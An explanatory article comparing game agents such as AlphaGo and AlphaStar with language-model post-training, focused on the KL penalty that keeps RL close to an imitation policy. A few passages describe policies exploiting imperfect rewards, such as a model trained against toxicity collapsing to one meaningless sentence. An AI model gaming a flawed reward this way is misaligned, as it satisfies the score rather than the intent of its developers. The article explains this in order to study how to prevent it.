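# Game agents trained by imitation and then by reward, as forerunners of language-model post-training

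## Imitation, reward and the penalty for leaving human behavior

Between 2016 and 2022, several game-playing programs learned in two stages. First, a neural network learned to predict what people had done in recorded games. Then the network played the game itself, and training made the choices that led to success more likely. The best known of these programs is AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Others played the strategy game StarCraft II, the building game Minecraft and the board game Diplomacy. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, follow much the same order. They first train the model to predict human writing and then train it to earn a reward. In both fields, developers have often added a penalty to the second stage that grows as the system moves away from what it learned from people.

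The game programs came first, but that alone does not show that language-model developers took the method from them. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that Google's latest Gemini models use some of the techniques DeepMind pioneered with AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, but does not say which ones. It is easier to show that the methods are similar than that one came from the other, and one short formula can express most of the similarity.

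### The vocabulary of the two stages

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. In Go, the situation is the board and an action is a move. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and an action is the next *token*, a word or a piece of one. All the policies here are neural networks, and training them means adjusting their numerical weights.

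*Imitation learning*, or behavior cloning, trains a policy to predict what people did. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) took 30 million positions from an online Go server and trained a policy to raise the probability of the move the human player had chosen in each. This procedure gives a blunder as much weight as a brilliant move. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem with text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. A model trained only to predict human summaries gets no signal that inventing a fact is worse than picking a different synonym, and it learns from poor summaries as well as good ones.

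*Reinforcement learning* (RL) provides the missing signal. The policy acts and receives a number called the *reward*, and each update makes the actions that preceded a high reward more likely. AlphaGo's only rewards were +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing one. It played against earlier versions of the same network, an arrangement called *self-play*.

Language models go through two rounds of imitation. In *pretraining*, the larger round, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers questions.

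The reward has two common sources. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a second network called the *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. RL then trains the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. With a *verifiable reward*, a program checks the output using an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker, so no reward model is needed.

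Among game agents, DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar had the training closest to language-model post-training. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe it in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar learned from human replays and then from wins, with a penalty whenever its action probabilities departed from those of the policy trained on the replays.

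| Stage | Game agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | Recorded games | A large body of text, then example answers |
| Imitation | Predict the player's next move | Pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning |
| One action | A move or an order | A token, or a whole answer when the reward comes at the end |
| Reward | The result of the game | A reward model's score, or a program's check |
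| Practice | Games against copies or earlier versions | Answers to prompts from a dataset |
| Reference for the penalty | AlphaStar: the imitation policy. AlphaGo: none | Usually the model as it stood before RL; in some recent recipes, none |

Lambert contrasts RLHF with a standard RL setup, in which the policy starts from random weights and each action changes the situation that follows. In RLHF, a chatbot's answer does not normally determine the next prompt in the training set. AlphaGo and AlphaStar fall between the two. Their actions affect everything that comes after, as in standard RL, but they start from a strong imitation of people. A penalty for moving away from that imitation is useful because the starting policy is already strong.

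### The objective and its solution

Let π₀ be the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the policy that imitation produced, and let π be the policy in training. For an action a with reward r(a), the penalized objective is to choose π so as to maximize

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

E[r] is the average reward when π picks the actions. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

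KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a)·log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

The sum runs over all actions. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in *nats*. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The weight β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

For a single choice the best policy has an exact form, and finding it takes only a little algebra. Write out both terms and take −β outside the sum:

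E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = −β·Σ π(a)·[ log π(a) − log π₀(a) − r(a)/β ]

The last two terms in the bracket are the logarithm of π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/β). Those products are positive but do not add up to one, so divide them by their total, Z = Σ π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/β). That gives a proper distribution:

π*(a) = π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Substituting it back turns the objective into

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first part does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and its score is β·log Z. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proves the result this way and concludes that maximizing a reward under a KL penalty amounts to matching a target distribution. That target is the human-trained policy with each action's probability scaled up or down according to its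 reward.

Under the resulting policy, the odds of action a over action b are their odds under the reference policy multiplied by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β), where r is the reward. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore leaves the policy unchanged, and doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. An action with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

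In theory, a small penalty also preserves the reference policy's relative preferences among equally rewarded answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers five possible answers with reference probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, of which only the first three are correct. As β shrinks toward zero, the best policy's probabilities for the correct answers approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which are their reference probabilities rescaled to sum to one. When β is exactly zero, every mixture of correct answers scores the same, including one that always gives the same answer.

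Developers choose β by trial or adjust it during training. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes how Ziegler and colleagues adjusted it in 2019, in an early experiment with RLHF on language models. They set a target for the KL divergence, and a controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2 percent per step. Lambert adds that later practice went back to a small fixed β, or to none.

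### A worked example

In this example, a game position has three legal moves, A, B and C. People play them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and a scoring system values them at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. C, the rarest move, looks much better than the others. The last column of the table shows what each policy would earn if C's score were wrong and its true value were only 0.1.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from reference (nats) | Expected value as scored | Expected value if C is worth 0.1 |
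|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.445 | 0.410 |
| β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.455 | 0.405 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 0.682 | 0.217 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.800 | 0.100 |

At β = 1 the policy barely changes. The reward gap between C and A is 0.4, so the odds of C against A, which start at 1 to 14, are multiplied by only exp(0.4), or about 1.5. At β = 0.1 the same gap multiplies the odds by exp(4), or about 55, making C nearly four times as likely as A. Expected value rises from 0.445 to 0.68, with a divergence of about 1.4 nats. Playing C every time would earn 0.8, but the divergence would rise to 3 nats and the penalized total would fall from 0.54 to 0.50.

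If the 0.8 was a scoring error, the β = 0.1 policy earns 0.22, about half of what pure imitation earns. At β = 1 the error lowers the reward very little, but a correct score would have raised it very little too. The formula cannot distinguish a good move that people overlook from a bad move that the scorer overrates, because r(a) is its only information about the move's quality.

The error in the reward has to be fairly large before the β = 0.1 policy does worse than imitation. The policy stays ahead as long as C's true value is above about 0.41, so the reward could score C at nearly twice its true value and the policy would still be ahead. Much therefore depends on how wrong a reward can be about behavior that people seldom show, which is also the behavior a reward model has the fewest training examples of.

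### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two distributions changes the answer. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the usual names. When one distribution is fixed and the other is in training, *forward* KL averages over the fixed one and *reverse* KL averages over the one in training. The penalty KL(π‖π₀) above is therefore a reverse KL. The forward version is

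KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(a)·log( π₀(a) / π(a) )

The difference is clearest with rare actions. Suppose the policy stops playing move C and shares its 5 percent between A and B in proportion. The reverse KL is only 0.05 nats, because the sum weights each move by how often the policy plays it, and C now has no weight. The forward KL is infinite, because people do play C and the policy gives it zero probability. Now suppose the policy instead finds a fourth move, one with zero probability under the reference, and plays it 5 percent of the time. The reverse KL is then infinite and the forward KL is 0.05 nats. A reverse KL penalty therefore discourages inventing new behavior much more than it discourages dropping a human habit.

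Lambert shows that the ordinary loss of supervised training equals the forward KL from the data to the model, up to a constant, so imitation minimizes the forward KL. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model would incur an infinite loss if it gave zero probability to any text in its training data, so it has to spread some probability over everything people wrote. This is why an imitation policy keeps a few percent for odd moves like C. RL with the usual penalty then minimizes the reverse KL from the policy to π*, which can remove much of that breadth.

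Textbooks call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* notes that the two directions can favor different solutions when the model is not flexible enough. A policy that can match its target exactly ends up at the target with either direction, so the labels don't distinguish the two in that case.

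A penalty set against a reward is a different matter, because there the direction changes the best policy even when the policy is perfectly flexible. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) writes out both objectives side by side. With the forward penalty, setting the derivatives equal across actions gives

π(a) = β·π₀(a) / (μ − r(a))

where μ is a constant, larger than any of the rewards, that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-move example at β = 0.1 this gives 0.17, 0.08 and 0.75, not far from the reverse solution. The gap opens as the penalty weakens. At β = 0.01 the forward version still plays move A 1.7 percent of the time, while the reverse version plays it less than once in 10¹⁶ tries. An exponential cuts off inferior actions far faster than a fraction does. Monte Carlo tree search, the lookahead method in AlphaGo, turns out to approximate a choice with a forward penalty of this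 kind.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares forward and reverse KL penalties in training a small language model on mathematics. It finds that reverse KL works better, probably because forward KL keeps the model more random than the task needs.

Reverse KL is also the more convenient direction to estimate during RL. Trainers cannot sum over every possible answer a language model might give, so they sample answers from the current policy and average log π − log π₀ over them. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) found that this estimate pulls the policy back as the formula requires when it is subtracted from the reward, but not when it is placed directly in the loss, where its gradient averages to zero. Some of the paper's runs with the estimate in the loss became unstable. A published β is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the penalty kept a model close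 to π₀.

### Three jobs for one penalty

Designers have used the penalty to guide exploration, to keep behavior human-like and to limit the damage from a wrong reward. The formula is the same for all three purposes, but the conditions under which designers could do without it differ.

In StarCraft II, the penalty was used in large part because exploration is hard. A player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game runs for thousands of steps. Vinyals and colleagues describe a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft without knowing how to use them, it loses more often, so the reward pushes it back to ground units. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the long, exact sequence of actions that makes aircraft effective. People already know such sequences, and the penalty keeps the policy from losing them before RL can improve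 on them. Likewise, in the three-move example, RL can discover that C is worth 0.8 only because imitation left a 5 percent chance of playing it.

A reverse KL penalty also encourages variety. It contains the negative of the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness, so subtracting the penalty from the reward gives the policy a bonus for staying random. One of Stiennon and colleagues' two reasons for using the penalty is that it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), on chess programs that play without lookahead, replaces the usual entropy bonus with a forward KL penalty toward a reference policy. This directs exploration toward moves that have some probability under the reference, whereas a plain entropy bonus would spread it over all legal moves alike.

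Human-likeness can be a goal in its own right. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that a self-driving car at a four-way stop has to follow the conventions other drivers follow, even if it could find a good solution by practicing against copies of itself. The paper's main test was Diplomacy, in which players depend on one another's cooperation. Each player's utility was its game reward minus λ times the KL divergence from a human-trained *anchor policy*, which is the objective above with λ in place of β. Even a perfectly accurate reward would not make this penalty redundant, because the agent would still have to cooperate with people.

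The penalty's use most closely tied to language models is protection against a wrong reward. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) adopted the penalty from control theory. They trained a network on melodies and then rewarded it for obeying rules of music theory. Those rules do not capture everything that makes a tune pleasant, so the penalty preserved what the network had learned from real music. Stiennon and colleagues' second reason for using the penalty is similar. Their reward model had learned from a limited range of summaries, and the penalty kept the policy from producing outputs too unlike them. Korbak and colleagues describe how, without the penalty, a model being trained to avoid toxic language may end up repeating one meaningless but non-toxic sentence.

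This last reason has little force for AlphaGo, because its reward was the actual result of the game rather than a guess about what somebody prefers, and Silver and colleagues describe no KL penalty in its RL stage. Lambert regards verifiable rewards as much less prone to this kind of failure than reward models, and reports that the recipes for two recent Chinese language models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, also leave the penalty out. His own group tested a small penalty while training a model to work in a computer terminal. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero.

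A policy trained with RL may stay close to its starting point even without a penalty. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the many policies that solve a new task, RL tends to settle on ones close in KL to the starting policy. The policy learns from its own samples, which early in training still mostly reflect what it learned by imitation.

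## AlphaGo: human moves first, then self-play

A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. Silver and colleagues narrowed the search with two kinds of neural network. A policy network picks out the moves worth examining, and a *value network* estimates who is winning, so the search can evaluate a position without playing every line to the end.

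### Learning from human games

The imitation policy was a 13-layer network trained on 30 million positions from 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the online KGS Go Server. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors. On positions not used in training, the network's first choice matched the human move 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier result from another group.

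The 57.0 percent accuracy came from a larger network than the one AlphaGo used in play, and it required averaging over eight rotations and reflections of the board. The smaller network used in the match program scored 55.4 percent. When both networks chose moves directly, the larger one won 69 percent of the games. But it took over ten times as long per position, and AlphaGo with the larger network won only 5 percent of its games against AlphaGo with the smaller one.

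In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) gave an earlier network the player's rank as an extra input to account for the weaker players in their data. The network won 68 percent of its games against a fixed opponent when the rank was set to 9 dan, and 49 percent when it was set to 1 dan.

### What self-play added

The RL policy started as an exact copy of the imitation policy. It then played against versions of itself drawn at random from a pool, to which the researchers added the current weights every 500 updates. For every move a that the policy had made in a position s, the update to its weights ρ was

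Δρ ∝ z · ∂log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where z is +1 if the policy won the game and −1 if it lost. This is a *policy gradient*. It makes all the moves of a won game more likely, blunders included, and all the moves of a lost game less likely. One game is therefore weak evidence about any single move, and the method depends on averaging over many. AlphaGo's policy played 1.28 million games in this stage, which took one day.

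Instead of a KL penalty, AlphaGo relied only on its human-trained starting weights and its pool of opponents. The pool kept the policy from specializing in beating its latest version. The earliest opponents in the pool were also close to the imitation policy, so the RL policy had to keep beating something like human play.

Without any search, the RL policy won more than 80 percent of games against the imitation policy. It also won 85 percent against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which simulated 100,000 games before each move. Silver and colleagues compared this with the 11 percent that Maddison and colleagues had reached against Pachi with imitation alone.

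More than half of the rise from 11 to 85 percent came from a better imitation network, not from RL. AlphaGo's own imitation network, also without search, won 55 percent of its games against Pachi, even with Pachi running 400,000 simulations per move. Why it was so much better than the 2014 network is unclear, since the 2014 network predicted human moves almost equally well, at 55.2 percent. The RL policy's 80 percent win rate against the imitation policy is the fairer measure of what self-play added.

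### Training the value network

The value network generalized poorly when trained on human games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but have the same result, so the network memorized the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones.

Silver and colleagues instead generated 30 million new games and took one position from each. The imitation policy played each game up to a random point, the program made one random legal move, and the RL policy finished the game for both sides. The first two steps made the positions more varied. Ideally the network would have predicted the result of perfect play, and games between copies of the strongest available policy were the nearest substitute. The training and test errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

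### How the search works

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree with the current position at its root and a branch for each move. Every branch carries three numbers. N counts how often the search has visited the move, Q is the average evaluation of the positions it led to, and P is the *prior probability*, which the policy network assigns before the search has examined the move. One simulation runs as follows:

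1. From the root, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q + u, where u is a bonus, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. If it has reached that edge often enough, it adds the new position to the tree, and the policy network supplies P for each legal move there.
3. It evaluates the position in two ways and averages them. One is the value network's estimate. The other is the result of a *rollout*, in which a small, fast policy plays the game to its end.
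4. It includes the evaluation in the Q of every move along the path and raises each N by one.

When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the most visited move at the root. The bonus is

u = c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where the total covers all moves from the same position and c is a constant, set to 5 in AlphaGo. At the start N is zero everywhere, so moves with a high prior get the first visits. Each visit shrinks a move's bonus, and after many visits Q decides.

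Suppose the search has visited the moves from some position 10,000 times. A move with a prior of 0.2 and 1,999 visits gets a bonus of 0.05. A move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 and no visits gets the same bonus. Q runs from −1 to +1, so 0.05 is small, but it can still decide between moves with similar values of Q. A low prior therefore delays a move without ruling it out. AlphaGo's search had part of the effect of a KL penalty during play, because it favored human moves until the evaluations favored other moves.

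Silver and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing parts one at a time and comparing the program's Elo ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated 230 points higher wins about 79 percent of games. The full program on one machine rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, to 2,177 without rollouts, and to 2,077 when a simple pattern-based policy replaced the imitation network as the source of P. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none.

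### The weaker policy was the better guide

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when P came from the imitation policy than when it came from the RL policy, even though the RL policy beat the imitation policy in four games out of five. But a value network trained on the RL policy's games worked better in AlphaGo than one trained on the imitation policy's games. So the 2016 program did not use the RL policy to propose moves during the search, only to generate the games that trained the value network.

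According to the paper, the imitation policy did better "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas RL optimizes for the single best one. But the paper's tournament results include no version of AlphaGo with the RL policy as its prior, and no experiment separates the effect of breadth from that of the other differences between the two policies.

The selection rule makes the explanation plausible. A policy that plays without search does best by putting all its probability on its best guess. Inside a search, concentrating probability this way takes visits away from every alternative, and if the guess is wrong, the program may need many simulations to find the better move. Policies trained on human games seem to spread their probability well across good moves. The first choice of Maddison and colleagues' network matched the expert's move 55 percent of the time,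 and the expert's move was among its ten most likely moves 94 percent of the time.

Speed cannot be the reason, because the two policies had identical structures. The constant c might be part of the reason, since a value that suits a spread-out prior may give too little exploration with a sharper one. Retuning c could have closed some of the gap. Developers who sample many answers from a language model face a similar choice between a sharp policy and a broad one.

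### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated that figure itself, which suggests it came from the imitation network, which was trained to predict human moves. Hassabis recalls that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

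The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the move must have had a very high Q to overcome such a low prior. Part of that Q came from the value network. In the version that played Lee, this network had learned from fast games that the full AlphaGo system played against itself, rather than from games between copies of the RL policy, as in the earlier version.

Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only loss. A search with a human-trained prior makes few early visits to a move that unlikely, which may be why AlphaGo handled it badly.

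### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Google DeepMind (2017) explained that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, add that human data may limit a system's performance.

The main change was to run the search during training as well as in play. A single network with random initial weights gives both the move probabilities p and a prediction v of the winner. At each position in a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations and converts the visit counts into a second set of probabilities, π_search, from which it picks its move. When the game is over and the result z is known, training reduces

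(z − v)² − Σ π_search(a)·log p(a)

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The sum over moves is the usual loss for imitation learning. AlphaGo Zero's network still learns by copying an expert, but the expert is the network's own search, which usually chooses stronger moves than the network does alone. The improved network then strengthens the next round of search. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber described the same loop for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017).

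Without human games to provide variety, the program relied on randomness during self-play. Random noise made up a quarter of the prior at the root, so that the search could try any legal move. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program also chose each move with probability proportional to its visit count. After that, it always played the most visited move.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

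| Program | Starting point | Handcrafted features and rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | Human games | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | Human games | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Random play | No | 5,185 |

To compare self-play with imitation directly, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on the KGS games. This network predicted 54.3 percent of the moves in a set of professional games. The self-taught network predicted 49.0 percent after three days of training, and the larger self-taught network predicted 51.3 percent after 40 days. The self-taught player was weaker at first but overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours, even though it was worse at predicting professionals' moves. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was better at predicting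 who won the professional games, but in the paper's table the self-taught network has the lower error, 0.177 against 0.207.

These results don't show that starting from human games does harm. The 100–0 result also reflects a better network design. When the researchers trained different designs on the same games, each of two design changes added about 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Master shared AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and network design, but it had handcrafted features and rollouts as well as a human start. The comparison with the KGS-trained network tests self-play against pure imitation, not against imitation followed by self-play. The experiments do show that human games were unnecessary in Go, and by the paper's estimate, training without them took only a few more hours. The program could use Go's exact rules to generate and score its own games; whether language models could do without human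 data is a harder question.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The program, AlphaZero, used a separately trained network for each game. A network trained on chess cannot play Go well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play*. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

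AlphaZero also independently discovered the 12 most common human chess openings and played each of them often during training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences in Go but later preferred variations unknown to professionals. It was also slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. Jacob and colleagues observe that people often find such programs' play hard to understand, even when they can examine the program's analysis move by move.

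## AlphaStar: StarCraft II play held close to human replays

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned StarCraft II from human replays. During the RL that followed, a penalty and an extra reward kept pulling it back toward human play. In 2019 it outranked 99.8 percent of ranked players on the game's official server. Vinyals and colleagues also trained a version without human data, and it ended up weaker than the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent.

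### Why exploration from scratch fails

Each player starts with one base and a dozen workers, mines resources, raises an army and tries to destroy the other side's buildings. The game runs in real time, and players see only what is near their own units. For each action, AlphaStar picks a type from several hundred, the units to carry it out, a target, and how long to wait before acting again. Together, these choices give roughly 10²⁶ possible actions per step. The reward comes only at the end of the game, as +1, 0 or −1.

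*AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the program's lead developers, lists the steps in a strategy built around the Banshee, an aircraft that can turn invisible. The player has to scout the opponent, put up a series of buildings, produce the aircraft, research cloaking, and then attack, cloak and retreat at the right moments. A player who leaves out any of these steps does worse than one who never tried the strategy.

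AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search, which needs an accurate model of what will happen next. Such a model is hard to get in StarCraft II because much of the map is hidden. AlphaStar therefore does not search, and its policy chooses every action directly.

StarCraft II strategies also beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million trios of agents saved during training in which each agent beat the next at least 70 percent of the time. An agent that practices only against its latest self can go around such a cycle indefinitely without improving.

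### Imitation on 971,000 replays

The imitation data came from 971,000 replays by players rated above 3,500, the top 22 percent. Vinyals and colleagues trained one policy for each of the game's three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg. They then trained the policies further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss mirror matches, this second step raised the win rate against the game's "Elite" bot from 87 to 96 percent.

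On the official server, the imitation policies averaged 3,699 points, above 84 percent of players. That is only slightly above the minimum rating in the main dataset and far below the ratings of the players in the last 16,000 games. Still, Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, was surprised that imitation worked so well. An imitation policy's mistakes tend to add up, because each one leads to situations that the human data barely covers. Such mistakes can accumulate over at most 200 to 250 moves in a Go game, but over thousands of decisions in a StarCraft game. Irpan had expected the method to need more replays than the game's publisher could supply.

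At this stage, Vinyals and colleagues wanted a policy that covered the variety of human play more than they wanted a strong one, since RL would have to build on whatever the policy contained. The imitation policies could build every unit in the game.

### Three uses of human data during RL

The RL stage started from the weights of the imitation policy, as AlphaGo's had. The KL penalty that AlphaGo lacked then applied throughout training.

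The paper's text does not give the direction of this penalty, describing it only as minimizing the KL divergence "between the supervised and current policy". Forward KL, which averages over the human-trained policy, seems more likely. Vinyals and colleagues call the method distillation, which usually means training a student on its teacher's probabilities. In a later re-implementation, Tencent's developers also put the teacher first when they wrote out their own KL terms. A forward penalty also suits the stated aim of keeping many human ways of playing in use, because it discourages dropping one much more than a reverse penalty does.

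The other addition was a reward for following a human plan. From each replay, the researchers extracted a summary called the *statistic z*. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. The policy receives z as an input. In imitation training, z indicates the player's strategy, and the researchers left it blank 10 percent of the time so that the policy could also play without it.

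During RL, each main agent got a z from a randomly chosen human game and earned extra reward for matching it. One part of this reward used the edit distance between the agent's build order and the human's, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Another part counted mismatches between what appeared in the agent's game and what appeared in the human's. Each part was active only a quarter of the time, so an agent could often depart from the human plan without losing reward if another strategy was more likely to win.

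The penalty and the z reward work on different scales. The penalty compares probabilities one action at a time, so an agent can stay fairly close to human play at every step while its openings become less varied. With z, an agent that currently wins with ground units still has to practice an air opening whenever it draws one, which can make that opening good enough to keep.

### What each use contributed

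Vinyals and colleagues measured these contributions in a smaller experiment on a single map, with Protoss against Protoss. On its Elo scale, a bot that never acts scores zero, the "Very Easy" bot 418 and the "Elite" bot 603.

| Use of human data | Test Elo | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 | +787 |
| RL starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 | +84 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | +380 |
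| The same, with z as well | 1,540 | +140 |

RL that only started from human play gained just 84 points over imitation (third row), which by the paper's formula for this scale means winning about 58 percent of games against the imitation policy. With the penalty, RL gained 464 points over imitation, or about 88 percent of games. The penalty restricted the policy yet made it much stronger, because in StarCraft II it also guides exploration. If the policy had only been choosing the best of a known set of actions, a penalty could only have lowered the expected reward.

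Choi reports that each rating is based on 11,000 games. The rating therefore measures one trained agent precisely, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. Training also lasted only 10¹⁰ steps, which is a little over two days at AlphaStar's usual speed, compared with 44 days for the full system. An agent without human data might have kept improving with more training. Since the researchers added the components in a fixed order, the results don't show how z would affect performance without the penalty.

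The choice of opponents also favors human data. The test set included 17 strategies chosen by hand and 40 early agents from the full training run, all of which had learned from people. An agent that had never seen human play was therefore meeting human-style strategies for the first time. This makes the comparison a fair measure of play against people, which was AlphaStar's goal, but a poorer measure of whether RL alone could eventually find a strong way to play. Still, RL alone scored 787 points below imitation, a gap probably too large for the choice of opponents to explain fully.

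### The league and its exploiters

Human data alone did not solve the problem of cycles. In the same one-map experiment, an agent that trained only against its latest self reached 1,519 Elo, almost as high as the 1,540 reached with the standard mix of opponents, but it forgot more. Its win rate against its hardest past version averaged 46 percent, compared with about 70 percent for methods that kept training against old opponents.

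DeepMind's announcement of the finished program, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes a related way in which RL narrows an agent's play. The agent concentrates on strategies that are easier to improve. The others do worse for lack of practice, and the agent drops them even if they were sound. An agent trained only to win can therefore become strong on average but remain vulnerable to an attack that no opponent uses in training.

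DeepMind's answer was a league of 12 agents that trained together, with frozen copies of them joining as further opponents. By the end it contained almost 900 players. The agents had different roles:

- Three *main agents*, one for each race, learned to beat everyone. They spent 35 percent of their games on self-play and most of the rest on past players, with preference for the hardest.
- Three *main exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the main agents and did not need to beat anyone else.
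- Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle.

Matchmaking favors hard opponents. An agent that beats an opponent in a fraction x of their games meets it with probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where p sets how strong the preference is. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90 percent of the time. The agent therefore trains often against a rare but effective attack, whereas in a uniform mix it could keep losing to that attack with little effect on its overall win rate.

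The league also used human data to reset its exploiters. Once a main exploiter had beaten all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or had run out of time, a copy of it joined the league and the exploiter went back to the imitation policy. League exploiters did the same with a probability of 25 percent. After a reset, an exploiter could begin its next attack from the full range of human play.

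Adding main exploiters to the one-map experiment raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full run, so the test may have favored agents that had trained against exploiters. But in the full run, the main agents also improved against the 17 hand-picked strategies, which were not in the league.

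### Ratings on the official server

AlphaStar played on the official server under anonymous accounts, without a z to follow.

| Agent | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3,947 | 3,607 | 3,544 |
| After 44 days in the league | 6,048 | 6,275 | 5,835 |

All three final ratings are at Grandmaster level, the highest tier. RL and the league together added between 2,100 and 2,700 points to the ratings reached by imitation alone. Each final agent played only 30 games for its rating, which started from an estimate based on an earlier version, so the differences between the races may not mean much.

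Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games do not measure how well AlphaStar holds up against someone who plays it repeatedly to find a weakness. The published replays show at least one weakness. In a game that the Tencent developers describe, a human player's worker moved out of AlphaStar's sight near its base. AlphaStar behaved as though the worker had left, and lost to an attack that the worker made possible.

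### How human the play stayed

In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar won all five games against each of two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. It could see everything visible to its units across the whole map at once, while human players have to move a camera. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either opponent. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, attributes the lower rate partly to imitation, but a later note on the page adds that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

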